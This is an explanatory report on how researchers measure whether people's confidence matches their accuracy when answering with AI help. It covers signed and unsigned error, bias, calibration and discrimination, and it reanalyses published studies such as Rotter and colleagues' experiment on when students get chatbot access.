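# Measuring whether people's confidence matches their accuracy when they work with AI

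## What is compared when people judge answers they reached with AI

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer was a guess. Psychologists have long measured it by asking people how well they did on a task and comparing their estimates with their actual performance. Researchers now make the same comparison for people who work with an AI, but in that case it is harder to say what their estimates refer to.

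A person might answer 20 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, believe that 17 of the answers are right, and have 13 right. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports averages close to these for 246 people who worked through law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. The person's *score* is the number of questions they answered correctly (13), and their *estimate* is the number they believe they answered correctly (17). The estimate minus the score is the *signed error*, here +4, an overestimate. The person might also rate, after each question, how certain they are that their answer is correct, from 0 to 100%. This rating is their *confidence*, and a 20-question test gives 20 confidence ratings.

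The work people produce alone is a fair sign of their ability, but it is a less reliable sign when they use an AI. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, points out that a novice with a chatbot can hand in work that looks like an expert's, and proposes that people then judge their own ability by the quality of that work. Koch synthesizes other people's studies, and the proposal still needs a direct test. But it raises the question of whose performance a person is judging, which has to be settled before anyone can mark the person's estimate right or wrong.

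### Three things a judgment can be about

In the opening case, people judge the joint answer, the one they submit after consulting the AI. Their judgment should be compared with the *aided score*, the score they get with the AI available.

A person can also judge the AI's own answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then asked how likely the model was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they put more confidence in the right answer only about 59 or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time.

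In the multiple-choice experiments, participants then answered the question themselves. They chose the model's answer in 82% of responses, so a judgment of the model and a judgment of the joint answer usually concerned the same option. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

People can also judge what they could do alone afterwards, which matters most to teachers. That judgement is compared with an *unaided score*. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with access to an AI assistant, and then predict how many of six test questions they would solve without it. Practice results are an unreliable basis for that prediction. Among people who had the assistant and no further intervention, the average share correct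 was 77% in practice and 62% on the test. Among people who practised alone, it was 68% and 65%. If everyone expected their practice rate to carry over, they would overestimate their test score by an average of about 0.9 of a question in the AI group and about 0.2 in the group without AI. (Both figures are calculated here from the group averages.) Maier and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse than a control group on a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline.

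A person can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. Suppose someone correctly believes that the chatbot alone would get 14 of 20 questions right. They override three of its answers, believe each change fixes a mistake, and expect a score of 17. But one change replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and the other two replace wrong answers with other wrong answers, so the score is 13. They judged the AI correctly but overestimated the joint result by 4. If they also expect to get 9 right on a similar test without the chatbot, and do, they have judged their own ability correctly too. Conversely, a student might know that 8 of 10 practice answers were right with the assistant's help, but expect to get 5 out of 6 right alone and get only 3.

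Fernandes and colleagues asked the same participants all three questions. After the task, participants estimated on average that they had solved 16.50 of the 20 problems with ChatGPT, that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74, and that they would have solved 11.61 without it. ChatGPT's own average over 100 runs was 13.65. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT's score by about 4.1 problems and their joint score by about 3.5. These differences were calculated here from the published averages. There is no actual score to compare with the 11.61 estimate, because these participants never took the test alone.

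Some studies measure whether people notice how much the AI shaped their answer. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared how much students thought they had relied on ChatGPT with how much their recorded behaviour showed they had. The match between the two is called "awareness calibration", but it has nothing to do with whether the answers are correct. A student can know that they copied an answer without knowing whether it is right.

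### Whole tests and single answers, before and after

An estimate of a total test score doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a person gets 13 of 20 answers right but believes 17 are right, and so must think that 3 are wrong. Rechecking those 3 is useful if they are among the 7 wrong answers, but if they are among the 13 right ones, the person will recheck correct answers and miss every error. The estimate is 17 in both cases. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which someone estimates 75% correct and gets 75% correct but is mistaken about which answers those were.

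Judgments of single answers carry more information than an estimate for the whole test, because a researcher can add them up to get such an estimate but can't recover them from one. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, asked students only whether they thought each answer was right, yes or no, and counting the yeses gives an estimate for the whole test. Researchers often call the two kinds of judgment "local" and "global", but the meanings of these terms vary. Fernandes and colleagues use "global" for the count people give after finishing the test. Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald (2026), in *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task*, use it for a person's general sense of their own ability, which a questionnaire can measure without a test.

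It also matters whether people are asked about their confidence before or after they answer. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compared the two. Participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots, 200 times over. They rated their confidence after every choice, and before every fifth trial they also rated their chance of getting it right. Among the 39 people analysed, overconfidence was much the same in both kinds of rating, and those who were overconfident beforehand tended to be overconfident afterwards. But the ratings made after a choice distinguished right choices from wrong ones, while the predictions did so no better than chance.

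This is because people have only their general success rate to go on before a trial, while afterwards they also know how quickly and easily they chose. People in this experiment made their predictions before seeing the dots, so they had less information than someone who reads a question before predicting. Estimating afterwards does not guarantee a more accurate total, though. In the ChatGPT experiment, the average estimate was slightly further from the truth after people had worked through all 20 questions. It rose from 15.96 to 16.50, while the average score was 12.98.

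Studies of unaided performance after AI practice also differ on this point. Maier and colleagues' participants predicted their total score before seeing the test, whereas Rotter and colleagues' students judged each answer after giving it. Comparing the two results therefore means comparing judgments made at different times as well as different teaching methods.

### Bias, calibration and discrimination

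A set of confidence ratings can be good or bad in different ways, as weather forecasts show. In a town where it rains on 3 days in 10, a forecaster might announce a 30% chance of rain every day. These forecasts have no *bias*, because averaged over the year they are neither too high nor too low. They are also well *calibrated*, because the stated chance matches how often it rains on days with that forecast. But they lack *discrimination*, because the forecast is the same for wet days and dry days, which makes it useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

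A second forecaster says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry day. Discrimination is now perfect, because anyone who learns the pattern can tell which days will be wet. But the average forecast is 69% in a town where it rains on 30% of days, so the bias is large and the calibration poor. A third forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between 0% and 60%. The average forecast is 30%, so there is no bias, but calibration fails at both levels because it rains on 30% of the "0%" days and 30% of the "60%" days.

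When people judge their own answers, "this answer is correct" takes the place of "rain". Bias is then average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, or, for estimates of a whole test, the average signed error. Calibration is how closely each level of confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that level. Discrimination, also called resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Some researchers use these terms more loosely. Pournaghdali and colleagues, for example, treat bias as the absence of calibration, and by that definition the coin-tossing forecaster would appear to have no fault.

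Averages over many people can also hide errors. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 people predicted the results of American football games and then estimated how many of their predictions would come true. On average, they got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. The typical individual's estimate was off by 15.73 percentage points, but the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out in the average.

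An accurate view of their own performance lets users who cannot check everything decide which judgments to keep and which to leave to the machine. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* starts from this idea in an experiment on diagnostic decisions, where confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked without AI support. Bias affects how much users check in total, because someone who believes 17 of 20 answers are right will set aside less time for checking than someone who knows that 13 are. Calibration determines how far a particular level of confidence can be trusted, for example whether being "90% sure" is enough to safely accept an answer without checking it.

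Discrimination helps a user choose which answers to check. Suppose 7 of 20 answers are wrong and there is time to check 5. A person with perfect discrimination trusts every wrong answer less than every right one, so they find 5 errors by checking the 5 answers they trust least. A person with no discrimination does no better than picking at random, which finds 1.75 errors on average, even if they know that exactly 7 answers are wrong.

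The same problem arises with the AI's own confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing a model's average error rate from knowing which of its answers are wrong. In its example, a model that cannot reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an AI whose confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong gives people a usable signal for when to accept its advice and when to override it.

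### One label, several quantities

Many of these studies report "metacognitive accuracy", but they use the term for different measures. The table shows what it refers to in five of them, and what each version would give for the person who estimated 17 and scored 13.

| Study | What "metacognitive accuracy" refers to | The opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | The gap between estimate and score | 4 too high |
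| Maier and colleagues | Score minus estimate, so that positive means underestimation | −4 (a signed error of +4) |
| Rotter and colleagues | The number of answers a person classifies rightly as correct or incorrect | Between 10 and 16 |
| Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald | One minus the size of the gap between share correct and average confidence | 0.80, if average confidence is 85% |
| Fleming and colleagues | How well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones | Impossible to tell from 17 and 13 |

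A higher number is better in some rows and worse in others. The Rotter row has a range because the count depends on how many of the 3 answers the person doubts are wrong. It is 16 if all 3 are wrong and 10 if all 3 are right.

Rotter and colleagues' results show that the choice of measure can change which students appear to judge their answers better. On an unaided test of eight questions, students who had practised with unlimited AI access correctly classified an average of 5.17 of their answers, compared with 5.84 for students who had practised without AI. By that count, the students without AI judged their own answers better. But the average signed error was negligibly smaller for the AI group, at +1.28 versus +1.34.

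## Signed and unsigned error in estimates of a total score

Someone who estimates 17 and scores 13 has a signed error of +4. The *unsigned error* is the size of that gap without its direction, so it is 4 both for this person and for someone who estimates 9 and scores 13.

signed error = estimate − score

unsigned error = |estimate − score|

The vertical bars stand for the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4 and leaves +4 unchanged. On a 20-question test, the signed error can range from −20 to +20 and the unsigned error from 0 to 20. An error of zero on either measure means the estimate was exactly right.

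For a group, researchers average one or the other over all n people:

average signed error = sum of (estimate − score) ÷ n

average unsigned error = sum of |estimate − score| ÷ n

The average signed error, or bias, equals the average estimate minus the average score, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both averages. They can't calculate the average unsigned error from those averages alone, because it depends on the size of each person's error. The average unsigned error is always at least as large as the size of the bias, and it is larger whenever some people overestimate and others underestimate.

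### Which way the sign points

Some papers subtract the actual score from the estimate, others subtract the estimate from the actual score, and Fernandes and colleagues do both in one paper. Their test of overestimation in the whole sample gives a positive t value (14.98), while their tests for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups give negative ones (−10.15 and −3.64), although both of those groups overestimated too. A t value here is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it has the same sign as that difference.

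Readers can usually tell from the printed averages which way the researchers subtracted. If the average estimate is higher than the average score but the reported error is negative, the researchers subtracted the estimate from the score. Multiplying the error by −1 then makes it comparable with errors calculated as estimate minus score.

Unsigned error avoids confusion over signs, but its names can mislead. Cash and colleagues call it "calibration error". *Exploring Performance Calibration in Relation to Better or Worse Than Average Effect*, a study of school physical education, calls it the "accuracy index", even though a higher value means the student's estimate was less accurate.

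### Three groups of four people

Suppose three groups of four people each take a test and estimate their scores.

| Group | Signed errors | Average signed error | Average unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2 | +2 | 2 |
| B | +6, −2, +6, −2 | +2 | 4 |
| C | +4, −4, +4, −4 | 0 | 4 |

By signed error, A and B are equally overconfident and C has no problem, but by unsigned error, A is the best group and B and C are equally bad.

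The signed average shows whether a group overestimates or underestimates on average, and by how much, but not whether any particular member does. If everyone in group A lowered their estimate by 2, every estimate would be right. The same change in group B would turn +6 into +4 and −2 into −4, which are the errors of group C. The bias would be gone, but the average unsigned error would still be 4. Nobody would be right, and the two people who already underestimated themselves would be further off than before.

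The unsigned average measures how far off people's estimates are, but not in which direction. Four people who all underestimated by 4 would get the same value as groups B and C. The direction matters if the aim is to get people to check their work, because someone who overestimates by 4 is likely to stop checking too early, while someone who underestimates by 4 will spend time rechecking correct answers.

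Group C's average is zero because errors cancel across people. Errors on single answers can also cancel within one person's estimate, as when someone doubts 3 right answers and trusts 3 wrong ones. In the football study by Cash and colleagues, errors cancelled across people enough to leave a bias of only −1.9 percentage points, despite an average unsigned error of 15.73 points. The researchers gave the same task to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, once a week for ten weeks. Bard estimated on average that 65.7% of its predictions would come true, and 56.7% did, a bias of +9.0 points. Its average unsigned error was 11.19 points. People therefore had a much smaller bias than Bard but a somewhat larger unsigned error, though the difference in unsigned error could easily be chance, since there are only ten weeks of data from Bard.

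### Splitting error into bias and spread

Squaring the errors is another way to remove their signs. *Accuracy of confidence judgments* (2010) gives the average of the squared differences as an example of a measure that ignores direction. Squared errors are harder to interpret than plain ones, because they are in squared questions, but they split exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

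Each person's error is b + d, where b is the group's bias and d is how far that person's error lies from b. The squared error is b² + 2bd + d². Averaged over the group, b² stays the same, 2bd averages to zero because the deviations d average zero by definition, and the average of d² is the variance.

In group B the bias is 2 and the deviations are +4, −4, +4 and −4, so the formula gives 4 + 16 = 20. The direct calculation agrees, since the average of 36, 4, 36 and 4 is 20. Group A has 4 + 0 = 4, all of it bias, and group C has 0 + 16 = 16, all of it spread. Groups B and C tied on average unsigned error but don't tie here, because squaring gives the two errors of 6 extra weight. (The variance in this formula divides by the number of people. Most papers divide by one fewer, which makes a visible difference for four people and almost none for four hundred.)

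When a paper reports the average and standard deviation of the signed error but no unsigned error, readers can still work out a range for the average unsigned error. It is at least the size of the bias and at most the square root of the mean squared error, which equals √(bias² + variance).

*Unskilled and unaware* reports how 653 students estimated their exam marks. The average estimate was 78.5 and the average mark was 67.8, a bias of +10.7. The standard deviation of the errors was about 14.4, calculated here from the published standard deviations of the estimates (11.5) and marks (16) and the correlation of 0.49 between them. The mean squared error is therefore about 114 + 208 = 322, and the average unsigned error must be between 10.7 (the bias) and 18.0 (the square root of the mean squared error). Bias accounts for a little over a third of the mean squared error. The rest comes from differences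 between students. Some overestimated by much more than 10.7, while others were close or guessed too low.

### How much error comes from noise alone

To get one figure instead of a range, a reader has to assume something about how the errors are distributed. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean m (the bias) and standard deviation s. Taking absolute values folds the negative part of the curve over onto the positive part, and statisticians call the result a folded normal distribution. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give its mean, which here is the expected unsigned error:

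expected unsigned error = s × √(2/π) × exp(−m² / 2s²) + m × [1 − 2Φ(−m/s)]

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. When there is no bias, m is 0, so the second term is 0, the exponential equals 1, and the expected unsigned error is s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s. When the bias is large compared with the spread, almost everyone errs in the same direction, so the expected unsigned error is close to the size of the bias. The table gives values in between, calculated here from the formula.

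| Bias (m) | Spread s = 1 | Spread s = 3 | Spread s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

A group with no bias and a spread of 5 has the same expected unsigned error as a group with a bias of 4 and a spread of 1. When the spread is 5, removing a bias of 2 lowers the expected unsigned error by only 0.3 of a question.

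Applied to the exam study, the formula gives an expected unsigned error of about 14.5 marks. If every student had lowered their estimate by 10.7, the bias would have been zero and the expected unsigned error would still have been about 11.5. Curing the overestimation completely would have removed only about a fifth of it. (Both figures are calculated here on the assumption that the errors were normally distributed.)

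Test scores never fit that assumption exactly, because they have a minimum and a maximum, but they can come close. Cash and colleagues' published figures for people imply a spread of about 20.2 percentage points. For that spread, the formula predicts an average unsigned error of 16.2, and the actual figure was 15.73. The formula will be less accurate for very easy or very hard tests, where scores cluster near one end of the scale.

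Random noise raises unsigned error even when nobody is systematically overconfident or underconfident. Some of the noise comes from people's estimates, because they remember the test imperfectly or pick a round number. Some comes from the scores, because luck affects how many guesses are right. Suppose a person has a 60% chance on each of 20 questions, knows this, and predicts a score of 12. This is the best prediction available, but it will still be off by about 1.7 questions on average, or about 9 percentage points. On a test of six such questions, a prediction of 60% would be off by about 17 points on average. Unsigned errors in percentage points are therefore hard to compare between a short test and a long one.

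ChatGPT's football predictions show the effect of luck in real data. Over nine weeks, its estimates of its own success rate stayed near 67% (standard deviation 2.2 points), and on average 66.4% of its predictions came true. Its bias was under one point, but its average unsigned error was 9.42 points because its actual success rate varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Anyone who gave the correct long-run rate every week would expect to miss by about 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 points (calculated here, again assuming normal errors), so luck in the games could account for all of ChatGPT's unsigned error. People's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points, which added a second source of noise.

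### When a smaller signed average is not an improvement

Suppose a training course moves every participant from an error of +1 to an error of −1. The signed average falls by 2 questions, a drop that would be highly statistically significant, and a paper could truthfully report that the course reduced overestimation. But everyone is still off by one question, so the unsigned error hasn't changed. If the course had moved everyone to −3, the signed average would have fallen even more while people's estimates got worse.

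Comparing the averages by their distance from zero, rather than by which is lower, handles that case but not group C, where the average is zero because large overestimates and underestimates cancel out. *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities* compared 59 school pupils who learned either from worked examples or by solving problems. The worked-example group overestimated their test results by 7.79 points on average, and the problem-solving group by 1.01. The paper describes the problem-solving group as more accurately calibrated because its average was closer to zero.

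The problem-solving group was certainly less biased, but a typical pupil in it was still probably off by about 6 points in one direction or the other, compared with about 9 in the worked-example group. These figures are calculated here from the published standard errors, which imply that pupils' errors had a standard deviation of around 7.5 points. The calculation assumes two groups of roughly equal size and normally distributed errors. On these estimates, the problem-solving group was still more accurate, but only by about 3 points, less than half the gap between the signed averages.

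The two measures can also rank groups in opposite orders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports an experiment in which 416 people in four groups predicted how accurate they would be on a task without outside help. The researchers expected bias to shrink from Group 1 to Group 4. Signed error did not differ significantly between the groups, and its average was farther from zero in Group 4 (−11.6) than in Group 1 (−5.5). Unsigned error did differ significantly, and it trended in the expected direction.

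This difference comes from the spread of the signed errors, which had a standard deviation of 30.9 in Group 1 and 21.1 in Group 4. By the folded normal formula, the expected unsigned error was about 25 in Group 1 and about 19 in Group 4 (calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations). Group 1 had the smaller bias because its large errors in both directions cancelled. Group 4's predictions were more consistently too low, but closer to the truth. A reader who saw only the signed result would have concluded that the training failed, but the unsigned result doesn't show that people in Group 4 underestimated themselves by almost 12 points on average.

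### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three meanings of "overconfidence" that researchers had often treated as one. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, as when you estimate too high a score. *Overplacement* is thinking you did better compared with other people than you did. *Overprecision* is being too certain that your belief is accurate. Of the empirical studies of overconfidence they found, about 64% examined overestimation, 5% overplacement and 31% overprecision.

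For overplacement, Moore and Healy compare the lead a person believes they have over someone else with their actual lead:

overplacement = (own estimate − estimate of the other's score) − (own score − other's score)

Suppose someone taking a hard ten-question quiz estimates that they got 3 right and that another person got 5, when both got 1. The signed error for their own score is 3 − 1 = +2, an overestimate. Their overplacement is (3 − 5) − (1 − 1) = −2, so they also ranked themselves too low, believing they were behind when the two were tied.

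Moore and Healy found this combination in an experiment with 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overestimated their own score by 0.79 but placed themselves 1.36 too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated their own score by 0.22 but placed themselves 0.48 too high. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well. Both estimates therefore move towards the score people expected beforehand, about 5, and estimates of others' scores move further.

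The medium quizzes resemble group C. The average signed error was only 0.01, but the standard deviation was 1.27, so students were typically off by about one question. On the easy quizzes, the bias was larger, but students were typically off by only about 0.8 questions. Both typical errors were calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming normally distributed errors.

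Signed error measures overestimation but nothing else on Moore and Healy's list. Unsigned error measures how far a person's estimate is from their score, but not whether it is too high or too low. Neither measures placement, which requires information about other people. Fernandes and colleagues asked about placement when they asked participants what percentage of the others they had outperformed, so the answer can't be used as an estimated score. A belief about placement also has to be checked against the real ranking before it counts as an error. For example, the "better than average" index in the physical education study subtracts a student's estimate for their peers from their estimate for themselves, so a student who really is better than average should score above zero.

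Overprecision can be confused with unsigned error because both concern how exact people's knowledge is. Suppose two people estimate 15 and score 12. One adds that the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 18, and the other is certain that it is 15. They have the same signed error and the same unsigned error, but only the second person is overprecise. To detect this, a researcher has to ask how sure people are of their estimates. Moore and Healy had students give a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, and worked out the range of scores that each student was about 90% sure of. The true score fell inside that range 73.1% of the time. The figure was lowest, at 55.1%, when students predicted their scores before seeing the quiz, and rose to 85.6% after they had taken it.

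Asking people to estimate their total score, rather than how sure they are of each answer, makes it possible to distinguish overestimation (rating their own performance too highly) from overprecision (being too certain of a belief). Moore and Healy point out that confidence in a single answer mixes the two. If a question offers two options and someone is 95% sure of an answer that deserves 70%, they have made both errors, and no analysis of that rating can separate them. With a total score, a person can make one error without the other, for example by being much too sure of an estimate that is too low.

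## Yes-or-no judgments of single answers

Researchers can also ask people about each answer separately. The simplest question is whether they think the answer is right, yes or no. Each answer then belongs in one of four cells, and a, b, c and d are the numbers of answers in each cell.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges it right | a | b |
| The person judges it wrong | c | d |

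People can misjudge an answer by trusting a wrong one (b) or doubting a right one (c). Their score is a + c, and their estimate is the number of answers they judged right, a + b. Subtracting the score from the estimate removes a:

signed error = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

The *agreement count* is the number of answers the person classifies rightly, a + d. The four cells add up to the number of items, N, so:

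agreement count = N − (b + c)

Signed error depends on the difference between the two kinds of misjudgment, and the agreement count depends on their sum. Suppose someone gets 4 of 8 questions right but says yes only to the other four. Then b and c are both 4, so the signed error is 0, which looks perfect, but the agreement count is also 0, the worst possible. Someone who gets 4 right and says yes only to those four also has a signed error of 0, but an agreement count of 8.

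The signed error still limits the possible agreement counts. For a given signed error, each extra right answer a person doubts comes with an extra wrong answer they trust, so the agreement count falls in steps of two. The person who estimated 17 and scored 13 out of 20 can only have an agreement count of 16, 14, 12 or 10.

Given both measures, a reader can work backwards to the two kinds of misjudgment:

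b = (N − agreement count + signed error) ÷ 2

c = (N − agreement count − signed error) ÷ 2

These formulas also work on group averages, because averaging preserves sums and differences.

Counting yeses can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose a person is 65% sure of each of 8 answers, and 65% of such answers are right, so their confidence is perfectly calibrated. If they have to choose yes or no, they will say yes all 8 times, because each answer is more likely right than wrong. On average, only 5.2 of the answers will be right, which gives a signed error of +2.8, although the same person might have said "about 5" if asked for a total. A positive signed error from yes-or-no judgments is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same error in a direct estimate of the total.

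### An experiment on when students get access to AI

Rotter and colleagues used yes-or-no judgments to test whether it matters when students can use a chatbot. Their 105 university students read three texts of about 650 words on social media and self-image, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They had to answer each question correctly before moving on to the next. Thirty-six students always had access to a chatbot running a small model from the French company Mistral, and the experimenter strongly encouraged them to use it. Another 32 never had access.

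For the remaining 37, a software agent decided when to make the chatbot available. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the most reward. The agent earned reward when a student finished a task and when it opened access after a failed attempt. It lost reward for opening access too early or before the student had failed at all. The researchers trained it on simulated students, whose behaviour they based on a pilot study of nine people. Once the agent opened access, the chatbot stayed available until the student moved on to the next text.

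All the students then played a drawing game, meant to clear the material from short-term memory, and took a test without AI. The test had nine questions, but the researchers found an error in one and left it out, so scores run from 0 to 8. For each answer, students said whether they thought it was right. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Always (36 students) | Timed (37) | Never (32) |
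|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.03 (1.83) | 5.11 (1.85) | 5.25 (2.00) |
| Agreement count | 5.17 (1.36) | 5.95 (1.51) | 5.84 (1.37) |
| Signed error | +1.28 (1.68) | +0.92 (1.59) | +1.34 (1.54) |

The timed group scored significantly higher than the always group, by 0.59 standard deviations (t(71) = 2.51, p = .014), and its agreement count was significantly higher by 0.54 standard deviations (t(71) = 2.32, p = .023). The timed group did not differ significantly from the never group in score (t(67) = −0.30, p = .762) or agreement count (t(67) = 0.29, p = .769). Rotter and colleagues did not correct for running several tests. Both significant results would remain significant after a correction for two comparisons, which lowers the threshold to .025, but neither would after a correction for all four.

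The researchers included signed error only for exploration and reported no test of it. The published averages and standard deviations give a t of about 0.9 for the timed group against the always group and 1.1 against the never group (calculated here), so chance could easily explain both differences. They also reported no test of the always group against the never group, for which the same calculation gives a t of about 2.0 on the agreement count, right at the usual threshold for significance.

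Before and after the session, students also filled in a questionnaire about how aware they were of their own thinking when working with AI. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their answers changed. Rotter and colleagues suggest that judging one's answers accurately and feeling aware of one's thinking may be separate, though they note that the questionnaire has not yet been validated.

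### Which answers students misjudged

The published averages are precise enough to recover the total number of answers in each cell. For example, an average agreement count of 5.17 in a group of 36 is only possible if the total is 186. The following figures were calculated this way for this report.

| | Always | Timed | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 143 | 107 | 88 |
| Wrong answers that students trusted | 74 (52%) | 55 (51%) | 56 (64%) |
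| The same, per student (b) | 2.06 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Right answers | 145 | 189 | 168 |
| Right answers that students doubted | 28 (19%) | 21 (11%) | 13 (8%) |
| The same, per student (c) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The never group was the worst at spotting its mistakes. It trusted 64% of its wrong answers, compared with about half in the other two groups. Its agreement count was still high because it made fewer mistakes and rarely doubted a right answer.

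The always group caught about the same share of its mistakes as the timed group, but it doubted its right answers almost twice as often as the timed group and more than twice as often as the never group. One student in the always group wrote that the AI had hindered learning "because later I wasn't sure about any question".

Some of these differences may be due to chance. If all the answers were independent, the gap between 64% and 51% would be about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2, and the gap between 19% and 8% would be about 3. Both figures, calculated for this report, overstate the certainty if some students say yes more readily than others, because each student's eight judgments then tend to go the same way. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem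 when vets examine both eyes of the same dog. Treating the two eyes as independent makes p-values too low, and the problem gets worse the more alike the eyes are.

The percentages are also based on group totals, which give more weight to students who made more mistakes and leave out anyone with a perfect score, who had no wrong answers to trust. They can therefore differ from the average of students' individual rates. Suppose one student trusts their only wrong answer, and another trusts 2 of 6. Their individual rates average 67%, but together they trusted 3 of 7 wrong answers, or 43%.

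Smith and Was (2014), in *Knowledge Monitoring Calibration*, call the share of right answers that a person recognises as right *sensitivity*, a/(a + c), and the share of wrong answers that they recognise as wrong *specificity*, d/(b + d). (Sensitivity here is only half of what "metacognitive sensitivity" refers to, since a person who says yes to everything has a sensitivity of 100%.) *Measure for Measure* (2013) compares ten measures calculated from the two-by-two table. Sensitivity and specificity together accounted for 91% to 99% of the variation in each of the other eight, and no single measure captured everything.

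Sensitivity and specificity were unrelated in that analysis, but Smith and Was found that they were negatively correlated. They asked students on an educational psychology course whether they knew each of 50 words, then tested them on the meanings. The correlation was −.53 among the 361 students with complete data. We would expect a negative correlation if some people say yes more readily than others, because they would recognise more of their right answers and miss more of their wrong ones.

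Students in the never group, who had practised without AI, trusted 92% of their right answers and 64% of their wrong ones. Those in the always group, who had used it freely, trusted 81% and 52%. The difference between the two rates, a simple measure of discrimination, is 29 percentage points in both groups and 37 in the timed group. On these figures, the never group was more willing than the always group to say yes, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

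### Why the agreement count rises with the score

A person who says yes to every answer judges all their right answers correctly and all their wrong ones incorrectly, so their agreement count equals their score. If students in the three groups had done this, their average agreement counts would have been 4.03, 5.11 and 5.25. The groups would have appeared to differ in how well they judged their answers, even though every student had given the same judgment every time.

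Against that baseline, the groups rank in the reverse order. The always group's actual agreement count was 1.14 higher than its score, the timed group's was 0.84 higher, and the never group's was 0.59 higher. This comparison isn't fair either, because a group with more wrong answers has more chances to gain by doubting them.

It is fairer to ask what the agreement count would be if two groups had the same score and each kept its own way of judging answers. The agreement count depends on the score as follows:

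agreement count = score × share of right answers trusted + wrong answers × share of wrong answers doubted

For the timed group, this is 5.11 × 0.889 + 2.89 × 0.486 = 5.95. With the always group's average score, it is 4.03 × 0.889 + 3.97 × 0.486 = 5.51. So if the timed group had known as little of the material as the always group, but had still recognised right and wrong answers as well as it did, its agreement count would have been about 0.44 lower. That is more than half of the 0.78 gap between the groups.

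The remaining 0.34 reflects how the students judged their answers. The two groups recognized almost the same share of their wrong answers, so nearly all of the 0.34 comes from the timed group trusting a larger share of its right answers.

The size of the two parts depends on which group's judgments the calculation uses. Giving the always group's rates to students with the timed group's score yields an agreement count of 5.52, so the score accounts for 0.35 of the gap and the judgments for 0.43. Neither version is more correct than the other, and both attribute roughly half of the gap to the score. (These figures were calculated here on the assumption that a group's rates would stay the same if its score changed. They might not, since a student who knows less may also doubt more.)

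The choice of rates matters more for the never group. If that group had kept its own rates but had the always group's score, its agreement count would have been 5.16, almost exactly the always group's count. The lower score would then explain the whole gap of 0.67 between always and never. With the always group's rates, it explains about 0.4. The two estimates differ because readiness to say yes helps on a test where most answers are right and hurts more on a test where half are wrong.

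Rotter and colleagues say that their results reproduce an earlier finding by Fernandes and colleagues that people who use AI cannot judge their own performance accurately. The always group had the lowest agreement count, but much or all of the gap between it and the never group may reflect its lower score.

### Correcting for chance

Another way to deal with unequal scores is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which researchers developed to compare two raters, such as two doctors reading the same scans. Here, the student is one rater and the answer key is the other.

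kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the agreement count divided by N. Chance agreement is the share of answers on which the student and the key would match if the student said yes equally often but without regard to which answers were right:

chance agreement = (share right × share judged right) + (share wrong × share judged wrong)

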